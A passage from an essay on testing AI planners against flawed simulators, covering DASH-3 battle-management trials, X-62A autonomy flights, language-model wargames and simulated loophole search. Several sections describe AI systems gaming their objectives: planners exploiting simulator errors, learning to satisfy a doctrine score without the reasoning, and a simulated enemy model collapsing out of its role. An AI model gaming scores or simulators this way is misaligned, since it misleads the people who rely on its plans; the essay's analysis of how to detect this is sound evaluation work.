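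In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or moving aircraft to another base after their airfield was damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute.

Henley doesn't identify the judges or their criteria, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 97% is an approval rate, and how well it predicts success in battle depends on what the judges checked. If they worked from the same documents as the tools, both could have missed a fact that wasn't in those documents.

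The human planners were also at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the problems lay outside their normal training and that they had one hour and about 20 pages of new material to absorb. The data were unclassified approximations of what they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the material beforehand so its software could read it. The 97% is also the highest figure among several tools, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

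Weather had caused the best-documented error in DASH-2, but the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include it. People added it by hand through "white carding", in which an organiser announces an event such as a delay or an airfield closure. This is a sensible repair for a factor that everyone knows is missing, but it may cover only some of that factor's effects. An organiser might announce that an airfield is closed without mentioning that clouds will hide a target from an infrared seeker.

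Automatic scoring would make the judging more consistent but not more expert. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores plans partly on how well they fit US Army doctrine. A program scores that fit by looking for listed features, and the paper says this is not a doctrine expert's judgment. A planner trained against such a score could learn to include the features without the reasoning that normally goes with them.

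A person's ability to notice errors also depends on how broad the tool's task is. At the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey argued that people can check narrow uses of AI because they still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. An officer who has matched weapons to targets for years has that intuition. Few people have it for a plan that combines cyber attacks, refuelling, satellites and air defence. Automation bias will probably have more effect when the person checking the plan lacks that intuition.

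### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

Testers can go much further when they can repeat a trial, as in air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the AlphaDogfight Trials, a knockout tournament of simulated dogfights between programs from eight companies. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran it as a feasibility study. In 2020 the winning program beat an expert human pilot in the final match.

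A simulated dogfight can differ from a real one in ways that favour software. For example, the simulator can give each program its opponent's exact position, whereas a pilot has to work it out from sight and radar. A policy that depends on that precision might fail in the air even if the simulated aircraft flew perfectly. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) states more generally that more of what an agent learns carries over to real use when the simulated sensors and weapons, as well as the aircraft, are close to the real ones.

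DARPA's developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy, and it controlled the aircraft on several flights. The adversaries and weapons were simulated. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A set-up still left out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission beyond air-to-air combat. The flights therefore tested whether a policy could fly the aircraft, which could reveal errors in the simulated aerodynamics, but they provided little evidence about what happens when the enemy jams a sensor or does something unexpected. The next step is a programme called VENOM, which is planned to use F-16s in their operational configuration and give the agent data from their sensors.

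Engineers have also used the X-62A to test a safeguard that doesn't depend on the policy being sound. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that compares the pilot's commands with a set of safety limits and smoothly blends in a backup controller when the aircraft approaches one. In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the software passed all 14 test points, some of which had a pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. Searching for failures in real flight could reveal errors that a search inside a simulator would miss.

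But those tests used a human pilot, so they don't show how the software handles an AI pilot that has learned to fly close to the limits. A guardrail also needs a limit that someone can write down and the aircraft can measure, so it can stop a policy from exceeding a safe roll rate but not from following a decoy. A convoy's guardrail could be a rule that no truck enters the river if the one before it sank more than 20 centimetres. If someone thought to measure the ruts, that rule would save most of the trucks at the muddy ford.

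### Language models as players and umpires

When no real opponent is available, one language model can play the opponent and another can decide what happens. Both are then part of the simulator's transition model, so their errors are simulator flaws like any other.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) shows how strongly the set-up can affect the result. Language models played two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons didn't change that. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations, but its players had fixed goals and chose from a menu of moves.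 League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

A plan that succeeds against the first Red might therefore fail against the third, even though the map, the forces and the model are nearly the same. Testers should vary the simulated enemy's instructions as they would vary friction. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in War on the Rocks (2026), object that such games reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. They suspect that the models escalate because their training texts are full of coercion and deterrence theory. If so, every version of the enemy will share the bias toward escalation, whatever its instructions.

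Comparisons with people give some support to both sides. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that language models and human experts behaved similarly overall in a wargame but had different strategic preferences. Changing the descriptions of the players' backgrounds did not affect how the models played. Those models are now old, and Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Shall We Play a Game?* that language models were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. A stronger player tests a plan more thoroughly but doesn't necessarily imitate a particular enemy better, because that enemy may be tired, badly informed or stubborn.

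Margo Cohen takes this objection furthest in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026). Cohen doubts that language models will ever be able to run a matrix game, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve, the way a professional does. Human players forget things, bear grudges and think about survival, and professional games exist largely to study how such people decide. A game played by a model that remembers everything and tries to reach a set goal would not show this.

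Advocates of AI wargaming mostly want it for exploration. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse, notes that human games are expensive, so a sponsor normally gets one or two runs with one group of players. Language models can play a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and enemy choices, and people can then play the branches that mattered. League and Dawson add in War on the Rocks that researchers can control AI players and run hundreds of games in hours. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes giving a model doctrine and historical cases and running it hundreds of times, and says the aim is not to predict.

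Exploration is a reasonable use of simulated games when checking a plan. If a simulated enemy blocks the road behind the convoy, an officer can judge whether the real enemy could do the same, so it doesn't matter that the idea came from a model. Cohen's objection applies fully only when a staff treats the share of games won as the plan's chance of success. Moorhouse warns that models produce rulings that "sound right and aren't". Thousands of runs will average out the luck in the rulings, but not an error that the model makes every time.

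Glenn Matlin, the first author of the optimistic 2025 paper, has since set out strict conditions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended games are dangerous because a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. The paper names five failure modes, and the convoy suggests what each might look like:

- Decision laundering: a staff that already wanted to use the ford cites the game as independent support.
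- Adjudication opacity: the umpire rules that 19 trucks crossed, and nobody can find out why.
- Role collapse: the model playing the enemy commander stops acting like one and begins to help the convoy.
- Escalation through adjudication: neither side chooses to widen the war, but the umpire describes a skirmish at the river as an invasion.
- Failure of strategic imagination: no player thinks of opening the dam upstream.

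Matlin concludes that planners and policymakers should not act on a wargame that uses language models unless it comes with a safety case that others can audit, and that ordinary benchmarks can't supply one. Until then, open-ended games should be used to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. Moorhouse's proposals are largely compatible with this, since both would use games to find weaknesses. They differ when a sponsor wants to act on the result. Moorhouse would rely on a competent practitioner who takes responsibility for the finding, while Matlin wants evidence that an outsider can check. Matlin's demand looks reasonable after DASH-3, where outsiders can't tell who did the judging.

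### Are loopholes found in simulated regulations real?

A planner can also look for gaps in laws and contracts. The loophole experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which a language model kept finding new tricks for 100 rounds, used SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations that officials later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments, trained the model to score well under the older rules, and checked whether its strategies matched the loopholes the amendments had closed. The researchers planted loopholes in the other 40 systems, half of which are set in invented worlds.

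The planning model writes its strategy in ordinary language. A second model matches the strategy to a fixed list of actions, applies written rules about their consequences, and calculates the score. The planning model has no access to the list or the rules, which makes it harder for it to exploit them by trying combinations of actions.

On the real regulations, the strategies matched 61% of the removed amendments, and 91% of the strategies matched at least one. Human annotators agreed with the automatic matching in 93 of 100 sampled pairs. In the airline example, one strategy involved nine of the ten loopholes that later amendments closed. It included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving the airport at the connection. Travellers do this in practice and airlines object to it, so the loophole doesn't depend on a simulator flaw.

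But the model may have remembered such tricks instead of discovering them, since it called this one by its usual name, "hidden city" ticketing. Sampling the same number of strategies from the model without any training already covered 54% of the amendments. In the invented worlds, where memory helps less, training did worse than untrained sampling, at 52% against 61%. The experiment is better evidence that a planner will use real loopholes when they raise its score than that training makes it good at finding unknown ones.

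After the researchers removed near-duplicates, about 13% of the strategies for the real regulations matched no amendment. These are the interesting ones for a regulator and the hardest to judge. Some may exploit real gaps that nobody has closed, while others may work only because the simulator leaves out a court, an inspector or a competitor who would respond.

Liu and colleagues tried to rule out that the model was exploiting the simulator. They showed it 441 pairs of strategies, each with one that had scored points and one that had not, and asked which the simulator would prefer. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, and mostly chose whichever strategy was shown first. They take this as evidence that the strategies target the rules and not the simulator's preferences. The inference is weak because a search can exploit a simulator without being able to predict it. Sims's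 swimmers couldn't predict anything, but the search still found the numerical error because twitching scored well.

The researchers interpret their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. They suggest that governments could use the method to test a rule before it takes effect, with experts verifying each loophole. This is a good use of the method because a false alarm takes up an expert's time, and a missed loophole leaves the government no worse off than before. A company that wanted to act on an unmatched strategy would first need a lawyer's opinion and perhaps a small trial.

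### Small trials before full use

Some plans that can't be fully tested beforehand can still start on a small scale. A retailer can try a new ordering rule in ten shops, and a ministry can try a new benefit in one district. The transferability approach similarly used about ten runs on a real robot.

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when such trials are worth running. It considers an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops, with a policy that is optimal in a simulator fitted to past data. The world may have changed since that data was collected. The operator can keep the policy, update the simulator from everyday results, try other actions in all units, or try them at random in a sample of units for a fixed period.

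Everyday results show only what happens under the current policy. If a shop orders 20 boxes and sells them all, it can't tell from its records whether it would have sold 30. Updating the simulator from those records doesn't change its estimate for 30 boxes, however many years of data come in. When demand for the larger order keeps drifting upwards, the loss from missing it grows with the square of the time, so a shop that keeps the old order for twice as long loses about four times as much. Similarly, a staff that always uses the highway could update its simulator after every trip and never correct its model of the riverbed.

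Trials can also cause losses. Parikh and colleagues prove that when nothing has changed, no strategy beats the simulator's own policy, and every test of a worse action loses something. In their simulated fleet of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines, updating from everyday results did best. When demand had shifted at many machines, limited experiments did best in most cases. Trying other actions everywhere is riskier, because nothing limits the loss and the operator can go bankrupt before learning enough.

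The proposed safeguard is a budget for how much the trials may lose, but the operator calculates that loss with the current simulator, which is wrong about the action on trial if the plan is an exploit. The convoy simulator predicts that three more trucks will get through by the ford than by the highway, so a budget for simulated losses would let the staff send all 20. They would do better to limit the number of trucks they put at risk, for example to five, whatever the simulator predicts.

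Even that trial could mislead the staff, because the real riverbed carries the first few trucks easily and softens afterwards. All five might cross, and the staff would then send the other 15 with more confidence than before. Five trucks would be a fairly good test if every truck had the same chance of arriving. The simulator puts that chance at 95%, while the true average is 55%. If every truck had a 55% chance, at least two of the five would fail to arrive 74% of the time, compared with 2% if the simulator were right.

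A trial has to reproduce whatever makes the full plan different from a small one. Driving one loaded truck back and forth 20 times would test the riverbed with much less risk, but only someone who already suspected the mud would think of it. Trials of new regulations have the same problem. A six-month trial in one district may be too short for people to find the loopholes, or too small for an accountant to profit from looking for them.

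Trials are even harder when the plan faces an opponent. Sending a few trucks across the ford first may reveal to the enemy where the rest will cross, and a surprise attack can't have a pilot phase. The staff can still test parts of the plan elsewhere, for example by driving the trucks across a similar riverbed at home. Like the X-62A flights, those tests would leave the enemy's response untested.

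### A safety case for a plan

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually write one for a system that will run for years, but the same form suits a single plan. Matlin demands that the safety case be auditable, meaning that someone outside the project can check each step.

For the ford plan, the claim might be that at least 16 of 20 trucks will arrive on a particular night in April. The staff would first remove one element of the plan at a time and rerun it to find out what the win depends on. If the ford loses its advantage unless the riverbed stays firm, a second win in the same simulator would not count as evidence, and the staff would need evidence about the riverbed from outside it, such as an engineer's measurements or repeated crossings by one truck.

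The case should also record how the staff arrived at the plan, including how many plans the planner compared, which tests it had trained on, and how often the team repaired the simulator and searched again. Each of these affects how much confidence a pass justifies. The case should list the judges and their criteria too, preferably written down before anyone saw the scores.

No such document can include a factor that nobody has thought of, so the staff also need a way to limit the damage if the argument is wrong. They might send the trucks in groups of four, measure the ruts after each group, and keep the highway open for the rest. This slows the convoy and gives up part of the ford's advantage, so the planner would propose it on its own only if the simulator contained some reason for caution.

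After each convoy, the staff should record how many trucks arrived and how many the simulator predicted. One convoy proves little, but a logistics unit runs many, and after a few dozen it would know how far the plans its simulator rates highest tend to fall short. Most battle plans will never produce such a record, but the supply runs, repairs and aircraft movements within them can. A staff could begin collecting those figures before using a planner for anything larger.
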